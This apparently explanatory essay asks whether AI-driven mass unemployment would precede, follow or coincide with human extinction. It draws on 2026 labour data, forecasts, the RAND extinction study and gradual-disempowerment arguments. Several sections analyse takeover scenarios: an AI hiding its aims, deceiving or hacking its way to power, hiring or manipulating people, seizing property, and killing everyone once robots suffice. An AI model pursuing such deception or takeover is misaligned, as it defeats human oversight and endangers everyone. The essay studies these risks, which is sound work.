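Suppose pupils need 20 lessons in the next hour. If the AI teaches ten of them, five people can teach the other ten, and the remaining five people can write five reports. If the ten people teach all 20 lessons instead, the AI can write 100 reports. The pupils get the same lessons and the economy gets 95 more reports, so it makes sense to employ people as teachers even though the AI teaches faster.

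People's wages in this economy depend on how much AI time they save. If a report sells for $2, an hour of AI time is worth $200. The two lessons a person teaches in an hour would take the AI 12 minutes, which is worth $40, so a school would pay a person up to $40 an hour. In general, if a person produces *h* units an hour, the AI produces *a* units an hour, and an hour of AI time costs *r*, an employer would pay an hourly wage of at most *w* = (*h*/*a*) × *r*.

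The weak point is *r*, because AI time is worth $200 an hour only while it is scarce. Suppose companies keep building AI systems until competition pushes the price down to $5 an hour, roughly what each one costs to run. A school would then pay a person at most a fifth of that, or $1 an hour. If the person needs $8 an hour for food and shelter, teaching stops supporting them once AI time falls below $40 an hour. They still have a comparative advantage in teaching, since the numbers in the table haven't changed, but they can't live on the pay. Transformer makes the same point, that people could keep a comparative advantage in some niches while much cheaper AI labour drove wages below a livable level.

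Cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper, so people might need less than $8. But growing food takes land and energy, and the owners of data centres and robot factories would bid for both. Whether people could live on their wages would depend on whether wages fell faster than the price of necessities.

Cheap AI software alone would probably not push everyone's wages this low. As long as robots are scarce or clumsy, people can still earn a living from physical work, though office workers moving into it could hold down the pay. Some customers would also pay extra for a human carer or teacher, as Karnofsky expects. The formula does not limit those wages because an AI service is not the same product. Once robots are as cheap and plentiful as software, only these jobs would be safe, and there might not be enough of them to employ most people.

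If wages fell below subsistence, a minimum wage would cause unemployment, because no employer would pay $10 an hour for work worth $1. People with savings, shares in AI companies or government support could survive with or without a job.

AI is still far too scarce to cause mass unemployment, but companies are spending heavily to change that. Goldman estimates that companies worldwide will invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

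### The labour market in late 2026

The United States showed little sign of mass displacement by the end of 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, partly because the labour force was shrinking. Job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which the economist Dean Baker, quoted by Xinhua, says is enough to hold unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. Layoffs in September were about 1% of payrolls. In early November, the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was 195,000, the lowest on record.

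Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in an economy where employers lay off around 1.6 million people a month. The count leaves out companies that shrink by not hiring, and it relies on the reasons companies give, when some may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. Meanwhile, construction jobs linked to data centres had risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the trend in construction as a whole, though those jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

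Many businesses don't use AI yet. Lichtenberg reports Census figures showing that 25.0% of US establishments use it, with the share above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the surveys up to early October, compared with 21.1% of firms with five to nine employees.

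The Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use, so it is hard to tell how fast adoption has grown. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. It then asked about any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", which may also change how some businesses answer.

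Surveys of workers give higher figures. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 28% of US employees said they used AI at least weekly, in a study by the polling company Gallup and two other organisations. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), written for Gallup, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in how much they collaborate.

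The share of working time spent using AI is more relevant to employment than the share of workers who use it. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, describes a national survey in which 45.2% of workers had used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026. They used it for only 6.3% of all working hours, and the time it saved equaled 2.2% of all working hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the time saved, only about one job in 45 would have been lost.

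Most companies say they have not cut jobs because of AI. In the Census supplement, 95.7% of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. These answers would miss jobs that disappeared because a competitor used AI, and executives may not know how many people they would have hired without AI.

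### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest evidence of harm is for people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used monthly payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the US. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect, then compared employment in the most and least exposed ones within each age group. They also compared workers within the same firm in the same month, so that a bad year for software companies would not look like an effect of AI. By September 2025, workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had seen a 16% relative fall in employment, while experienced workers had seen no such fall.

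In their August 2026 revision, which uses data up to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put employment of these young workers 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, as Webb's account of attrition would predict. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their work.

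The labour market as a whole can look healthy even when young workers in occupations exposed to AI face a 19% shortfall in employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers in identified occupations when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs. The lab sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, and the two most exposed groups accounted for about 66% of the jobs. If young workers had the same mix of occupations as everyone else, a 19% shortfall among those in the two most exposed groups would amount to about 0.9% of all jobs. For workers of all ages, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed.

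AI may not be the cause of the employment gap for young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms or account for remote work and higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. They list further problems in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision. Some of the differences began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gaps are larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of statistical method.

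The Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges that other researchers disagree about the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring. But Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at US firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not. The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that AI is responsible, because if AI were replacing junior staff, firms that encouraged its use should be hiring fewer of them than other firms.

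Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment instead of payrolls. They used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for their first jobs. Unemployment did not spike compared with previous summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not looked for one recently added nearly two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

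Both this study and the Stanford one could be right. A graduate who can't find a programming job and becomes a home health aide, a less exposed occupation, widens the gap in the Stanford data but counts as employed in the household survey. This is how movement to other jobs should work, but it would also make the early stages of a larger displacement hard to see in the unemployment rate, which might rise only when the other jobs began to run out.

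The evidence so far makes it plausible that mass unemployment would arrive long after AI became able to do most jobs, and Kokotajlo's argument depends on such a delay. But employment figures don't indicate how likely extinction is, and a long delay in job losses doesn't guarantee a quick takeover. A shortage of capable robots, for example, could delay both extinction and job losses.

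## The argument that mass unemployment would come first

A shortage of capable robots would delay job losses, but it might delay extinction for longer. To replace a warehouse worker, an employer needs a machine that can do one job. An AI that outlived humanity would need machines for every job that kept it running, and something would first have to kill eight billion people. The argument that mass unemployment would come first rests mainly on such obstacles to extinction, and less on reasons to expect job losses soon.

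### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They began with that hypothesis because they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to be wiped out.

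They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. They also set aside disasters short of extinction, including the collapse of society. Extinction is a very hard standard to meet. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the species.

The team looked at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The team was less sure about pandemics. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes its conclusion that it cannot tell whether a pandemic is a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".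 The main obstacle for the AI would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But the authors accepted that producing much more powerful greenhouse gases on a large scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, though they found it unclear how AI would cause it.

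Vermeer thinks none of these extinctions could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working once nobody was left to maintain it. He thinks this would be very hard, but that someone could plausibly build an AI with all of these abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

Other researchers are less confident that humanity would survive a nuclear war. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports on a Lancet study that names malicious use of AI and nuclear war as unlikely extinction threats this century. The word "conclusively" also makes RAND's hypothesis easy to defend, because a scenario can be a serious risk even if no one can prove it would work.

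The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a far more intelligent system would not need any of RAND's three methods. That may be true, but nobody can test it, and the same reasoning would support almost any claim about what such a system could do.

The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take control without killing everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people, about one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and after which the country surrendered. This count leaves out the soldiers who died in the fighting, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, whereas an AI might have no army. On the other hand, the occupation ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany, and after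 a worldwide AI takeover there would be no other countries to do that.

One reader complained that the Observatory was judging RAND by a different standard, since RAND had chosen to study ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defence of RAND, but if the Observatory is right that an AI in control could take as long as it liked, the obstacles RAND found would delay the last death without delaying the point of no return. They are a good reason to expect mass unemployment first if extinction is dated by the deaths, but have little bearing on the order if it is dated from the loss of control.

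### Machines that need people

To keep working after human extinction, AI would need robots to replace its human maintainers, and such robots could also replace people in other jobs. RAND researchers, as quoted by The Sociable, wrote that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Vermeer argues that killing the last survivors would take further action after society had started to collapse. Even an AI that was indifferent to its own survival would therefore have to keep operating during the collapse.

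Robots that could mine copper, repair transformers and maintain a chip factory without human help could probably also lay bricks, stack shelves and clean hotels. Employers would want to buy them, so most workers might lose their jobs before AI could keep running without people.

AI would need far fewer robots than employers would, so there could still be a gap between the two events. Its length depends on how fast the number of robots grows. Suppose that 50 million people do the work AI depends on, that the world has 3.5 billion workers, and that one robot replaces one person. Replacing half of all workers would take 1.75 billion robots, 35 times as many as AI would need. If the number of robots doubled every year, growing from 50 million to 1.75 billion would take about five years. If it doubled every three months, it would take about 15 months.

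If *n* robots can keep AI running, *N* robots would displace most workers, and the number of robots doubles every *D* years, then an AI could survive without people *D* × log₂(*N*/*n*) years before most people lost their jobs.

Software would shorten the gap, because it can displace office workers without any robots. If it had displaced 40% of all workers, robots would have to displace only another 10%, or 350 million people. The gap would then be just under three doublings instead of five. If software had displaced more than half of all workers, and they could find no other jobs, mass unemployment would come before the robots.

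The figure of 50 million is only an illustration. It could be far too low, because a chip factory's suppliers have suppliers too, and all their workers need food, housing and doctors. It could also be too high, because an AI with no human customers might need much less electricity and far fewer new chips.

The Observatory suggests that an AI could do without robots by stealing money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hiring people. This might help it take control, but it would not help it kill everyone, because the people it hired could not maintain it once they were dead.

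An AI that had already taken control might also deliberately keep people in work. It could employ nearly everyone to build power stations and robot factories, which would lower unemployment after the takeover. If it killed everyone as soon as it had enough robots, mass unemployment would never happen. If it replaced people one industry at a time and left them alive for a while, mass unemployment would come before extinction. Nobody can say which is more likely, because it depends on the aims of a system that does not exist yet. In both cases, humans would have irreversibly lost control before any mass unemployment began.

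### Slow adoption and early warnings

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will come close to taking control. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool, think people can remain in control of it, and expect it to change the world at the speed of earlier inventions. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

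Their argument distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, developing products, and people deciding to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough could take decades to transform the economy. They reject fast-takeoff scenarios and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

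If they are right, the harms of AI should appear gradually, and institutions should have time to respond. For catastrophic risks, they recommend resilience, making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They think drastic measures to control a hypothetical superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

This view gives less support to "mass unemployment first" than it may seem. If AI takes decades to spread, the job losses will take decades too, and if people move into jobs controlling AI, mass unemployment may never arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future with neither mass unemployment nor extinction. They do not put a probability on it, but they consider it the median outcome.

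Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. They conclude that someone should find out how to make testing faster, and criticise people who treat the delay as the end of the discussion.

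Although the essay rejects a fast takeoff outright, Kapoor and colleagues say in the November statement that they take recursive self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress towards it to get early warnings. Their first results are evidence against it happening soon, since expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. The group also sees a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones.

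Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the opposing view, in which AI automates most AI research within a few years and the resulting superintelligence transforms the world very soon afterwards. Williams thinks this view should not be dismissed, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. Their support is a reason to examine the view carefully, but it is weak evidence that their timetable is right.

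Slow adoption would hold back job losses, but not necessarily the danger from a model that a company kept for its own research. It could therefore make extinction *more* likely to come first.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that an AI nobody has adopted controls nothing. This is a good answer unless an AI could gain power that people didn't choose to give it, by hacking or deception, as Kokotajlo and others fear.

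Early harms might also give little useful warning. Heavy job losses would give a government good reason to pay for retraining but no evidence about whether the next model was hiding its aims.

### Whether angry workers could stop AI in time

Governments might stop AI because of job losses, even if they never worried about extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, that people who fear extinction should count on this. They are responding to the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggested that it might be better to let AI accidents happen and use them to win support for a ban on dangerous AI research.

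Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is right to let people come to serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also doubt that doing so would work. Companies could explain away a small accident as a fixable glitch, and a very large one might come too late. A deceptive AI might cause no accidents until it was powerful enough to win.

Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses would be harder to explain away. If AI displaced workers quickly, many would have no time to retrain, and others would not try because they would expect AI to take their next job too. They compare the likely anger to that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Trade unions would join the campaign, and so might small businesses and employers' organisations that had never taken an interest in AI safety. Labour movements in many countries could then demand an international ban on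 research into more powerful AI to protect jobs, and the ban would also protect people from extinction.

The plan only works if workers lose their jobs quickly. If they lost them gradually, new industries would hire some of them, governments could calm the rest with small concessions, and many people would blame themselves for failing to keep up. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore conclude that supporters of a ban might have to encourage automation for a time and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

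They call this "ethically dubious" but less dubious than exploiting accidents, because most people already accept that firms may replace workers with machines. They also admit that the plan could increase the danger. Unemployed experts might misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders who refused to cooperate with other countries, and rising tensions could make nuclear war more likely. Some campaigners would also need to speed up automation while others organised the people harmed by it, and the plan could collapse if the public found out.

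Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that unrest might come too late, because there are many barriers to automating jobs and fewer to building a dangerous model. They reply that such models need enormous investment, and that investors want profits, so AI companies have to release products along the way. They expect those products to cause rapid automation before any model can threaten humanity.

The economy of 2026 is evidence against this reply, because investors are already funding more capable models even though there has been no large loss of jobs. AI companies can also earn money from products that help people do their work instead of replacing them.

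Even a sudden loss of jobs might not produce a ban soon enough. Suppose unemployment became severe in 2030, campaigners needed two years to win over the most important governments, and the governments needed two more to negotiate a ban and start enforcing it. The ban would begin in 2034, which would be too late if an AI could take over in 2033. Faster progress in AI would make the shock the plan needs more likely, but would leave less time to act on it. The campaign could start earlier if workers saw the losses coming, and Sterri and Skjelbred count on such expectations as well as on actual unemployment.

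Workers might also win a ban on using AI rather than on developing it, because they have an immediate interest in stopping employers from using it. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on use would probably not stop research. It would protect jobs while companies went on building stronger models.

Fear of extinction might have political effects sooner than unemployment does. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that extinction became an urgent issue for lawmakers, investors and the public in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views when few Americans had lost their jobs to AI. Public attention is still far from producing an enforceable ban.

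If unrest stopped AI in time, it would probably do so before unemployment came close to half the workforce. Severe unemployment would be followed by a ban, and neither mass unemployment nor extinction would happen.

### How soon forecasters expect large job losses

The best-known forecast of rapid job loss comes from Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of how far apart the predictions are. Starting from the November 2026 rate, American unemployment would reach 10% if about 6% of people with jobs lost them and kept looking for work, and 20% if about 17% did. Amodei's forecast is therefore of severe unemployment, and even its upper end is far below mass unemployment.

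Amodei's five-year forecast ends in May 2030, and so far there is little sign of the rise in unemployment he predicted. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". But McCrory was describing the present, and the forecast had almost four years left.

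Anthropic still warns of mass unemployment. Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) reported in September that the company thought both outcomes were possible by 2030. However, "mass unemployment" has no agreed threshold in public debate, and people often use the term for rates that this report would class as severe.

Most economists expect much less disruption. Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, along with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

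According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, they expected unemployment of only about 6% even in the rapid scenario. They expected labour force participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050, or around ten million jobs, to AI.

The unemployment rate excludes people who stop looking for work, so a rate of 6% could understate the problem. Half of the fall by 2050 is 3.8% of all adults. If all of these people still wanted jobs and official unemployment was 6%, about 12% of everyone who wanted work would be without it. That would be severe, but still far from mass unemployment.

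These are surprisingly mild forecasts for a world where robots can do nearly all factory work and housework. To explain them, economists cited shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity. Such delays are easy to believe for 2030 but harder for 2050, when employers would have had 20 years to use machines that were already as cheap as people.

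Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon such AI would arrive. Faster progress in AI would therefore not settle the argument about jobs.

Forecasters elsewhere also expect small changes. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the panel's forecast for white-collar jobs. The forecasting site Metaculus publishes predictions of total US employment in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. Ľuboš Saloky, one of the site's professional forecasters, expects a larger fall when he counts people who give up looking for work (*Introducing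 the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*).

| Forecast | For | What it predicts | Level of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | By May 2030 | 10 to 20% unemployment | Severe |
| LEAP, median expert | 2030 | 2% more white-collar jobs | Neither severe nor mass |
| Economists, if AI progress is rapid | 2030 | About 6% unemployment | Neither severe nor mass |
| Metaculus, median | 2035 | 4% fewer jobs | Neither severe nor mass |
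| Saloky | 2035 | About 11% fewer jobs | Severe, if those people still want work |

Patrick Molgaard, another professional forecaster at Metaculus, thinks job losses could be slower than AI's abilities would suggest. He points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, even though their work was effectively obsolete.

Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a May poll that asked economists whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years. Fewer than 10% agreed and a quarter disagreed, after weighting for confidence, but almost two-thirds were uncertain.

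Employers who took part in the World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2027* (2026) are more optimistic. They expect 89 million more jobs by 2032, although the report warns that one in seven workers could be left behind.

Predictions of mass unemployment come mostly from inside the AI industry, where Time magazine found a near-consensus that most people would soon lose their jobs. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tawil describes a broader group of "alarmed" observers who expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. That could happen without causing mass unemployment if enough physical and personal work remained.

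The outside forecasters may have underestimated how soon AI would gain new abilities. Wladawsky-Berger reports that LEAP's median expert gave only a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex mathematical problem by 2030. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than a year later. If AI's abilities keep arriving earlier than experts expect while job losses stay small, an AI capable of taking over could appear long before mass unemployment.

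## The argument that job loss and extinction are one process

Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* that mass unemployment and extinction would often be a single event. Asking which would come first assumes that they are separate. Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, thinks both would happen because people can't get what they want when more capable agents want something else.

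At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that superhuman intelligence threatened humanity's existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant its effect on jobs, and Twitter users mocked the suggestion. *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* recalls the exchange and asks whether the two threats are as separate as they sound.

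### Losing at everything

Grace's argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI that can do everything better than humans can.
2. They will turn it into agents that act independently and do what they want.
3. Those agents will not want the right things.

People influence the world by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. If the premises are true, AI agents with different aims will beat them at all of these, and lost wages would only be the most visible loss. Grace finds it implausible that people could be unemployable and still do well at political strategy or persuasion. Humans would keep only the power that AI chose to give them. Exterminating humanity would be one unusual way for AI to use its advantage, but it could also win "in a trillion small familiar ways".

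Grace accepts that either event could happen alone. AI that cared about people in the right way could take every job without killing anyone, and an extremely competent AI could kill everyone while they still had jobs. If people lost only their wages and kept their other sources of influence, Grace would expect enormous upheaval but probably not extinction.

Extinction requires all three premises, while mass unemployment requires little more than the first, provided that the AI is cheap. In a companion post, Grace writes that a large new supply of cognitive labour would be good in itself, and that a more unequal distribution of it would be bad but not fatal. The danger Grace describes is that most of it would go to new agents whose values are incompatible with human flourishing.

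People could also lose influence before they lose their jobs. Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. Suppose such a team wins customers because it works fast, which it can do because its human member approves whatever the assistant drafts. That person has a job but little effect on the work. If most jobs became like this, unemployment would be a late sign that people were losing influence, or might not appear at all.

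### Why governments and companies serve people

Grace's argument involves AI agents with their own aims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, without any system planning a takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that governments and companies mostly serve people, and give two reasons for it. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't function without people. A government funded by taxes has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and in work. To crush a protest, it needs soldiers who will obey, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society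 without it.

Suppose AI does more and more of a country's work. Households earn less, so companies pay more attention to other customers. The government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, so it loses little if its citizens become poorer or less educated. Once AI also runs the police and the army, the government no longer needs soldiers' consent. Elections continue, but AI writes much of what voters read, and the AI companies spend some of their profits on lobbying. Each of these changes leaves citizens less able to resist the next.

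The nearest existing examples are rentier states, which fund themselves with income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. Many give citizens little political influence. But several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously, and Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Rentier states are better evidence that people could lose influence than that they could lose their livelihoods. They are also an incomplete test because they all still need human soldiers and officials.

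David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as it was told. A company's AI might raise profits and a government's AI might keep the government in power, while no comparable AI worked for everybody else.

People might fight back, however. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes matters worse. He points to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which English farm workers smashed threshing machines, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than farm labourers were. Jedlička also expects disempowerment to differ between countries because, for example, the European Union has a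 tradition of protecting workers and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy. But he expects people whose incomes depend on AI companies to defend the new order, so resistance might lead to a long conflict rather than victory.

Resistance would also have to come early. The writers had leverage in 2023 because the studios needed scripts. A strike would not hurt a studio that could make films without people.

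### Living without wages

Some people consider technological unemployment the main danger from AI, because they think society protects people largely in return for their work. On this view, even a hostile AI would rather trade with humans or enslave them than kill them as long as they stayed competitive at most tasks, but nothing would protect them once their work was worthless.

Retired people are a counterexample. They do no paid work, but in rich countries they live on pensions and savings, and politicians are afraid to offend them. Their example is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers who help to pay for their pensions and expect to retire themselves. If AI did all the work, there would be no such workers.

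People could also live on what they own. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, agrees that human wages would disappear but doubts that humans as a whole would lose economic power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among them may leave them with little to save. If their pay stays high, governments can tax more than half of it and give the money to people. Davidson expects wealth to become more concentrated, perhaps severely, because only a small fraction of people own much capital, but it would still belong to humans.

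AI could end up with the wealth only if people let it own property, or let it manage their property in ways that did not serve them. Suppose this happens, and AI systems begin with 1% of the world's wealth. Suppose also that their wealth grows by 30% a year, while human wealth grows by 5%.

| | Human wealth compared with the start | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1× | 99% |
| After 21 or 22 years | almost 3× | about 50% |
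| After 43 years | about 8× | about 1% |

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get what they need. The people in this example could buy more and more of anything that factories can produce in unlimited quantities, but the supply of land is fixed. If people had to buy or rent all the land they used, and everyone spent the same proportion of their wealth on it, humans could afford only about 1% of the world's land after 43 years, while farming now uses more than a third.

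People who owned enough land to live on would not have to buy any and would have little reason to sell. They could use robots to farm their land. People without property would depend on transfers, such as a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone). *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) accepts that some form of basic income may become necessary if AI automates nearly all work. A basic income would probably require international coordination, because owners could otherwise move their capital to countries with lower taxes.

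Kulveit and colleagues think transfers would only shift the burden to the state. People with no economic power would rely on it for protection when it had less reason to protect them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, gives the usual reply that humans could still vote and regulate AI. But if AI systems gained citizenship and the vote, they could soon outnumber people and abolish the transfers.

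Having an income is therefore not the same as having power, and *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* argues that most proposals address income but neglect power. To keep power, people might have to reserve certain jobs for humans, such as those in politics or infrastructure, even where AI would do them better. These jobs might be very different from the ones a government would protect if it only wanted to prevent hardship.

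A misaligned AI could also take people's property by force. This would be separate from job loss and could happen to people who still had jobs. AI systems might respect one another's property to protect their own from theft, but they could still take people's. European colonists had elaborate property laws among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there.

Theft is linked to job loss because police officers and judges, who protect property, could lose their jobs too. If AI replaced them, people's property would be only as safe as that AI chose to keep it.

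### From losing influence to dying

The argument is weakest in its step from people losing all their influence to extinction, because something would still have to kill every one of them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy built around AI might stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) imagines AI gradually automating enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, who then die from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. Critch puts the chance of extinction by this route at 50%, in addition to a 35% chance that humanity dies out after losing control of one of the first AGI systems. In most of Critch's gradual scenarios, the last humans die between 2040 and 2050.

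Critch's reason is that a growing and increasingly powerful fraction of humans would be content to let it happen. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also thinks humans would be unlikely to survive gradual disempowerment for long.

Davidson finds it hard to see why the last powerful humans, such as Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies, would let themselves lose power if their AI was aligned. They could ask it what was about to happen, and it would tell them the truth. Only a few people would have to agree to stop, and they would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Davidson guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

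A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong makes a similar objection. The commenter asks why no politician would win an election by promising to stop the economy from building gold statues for AI gods while everyone starved. The commenter also asks how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and finds it easier to imagine a few people becoming extremely rich. That could be terrible for everyone else. But even if a dictator controlled every AI and let billions starve, the dictator's family would still have food, so humanity would not be extinct.

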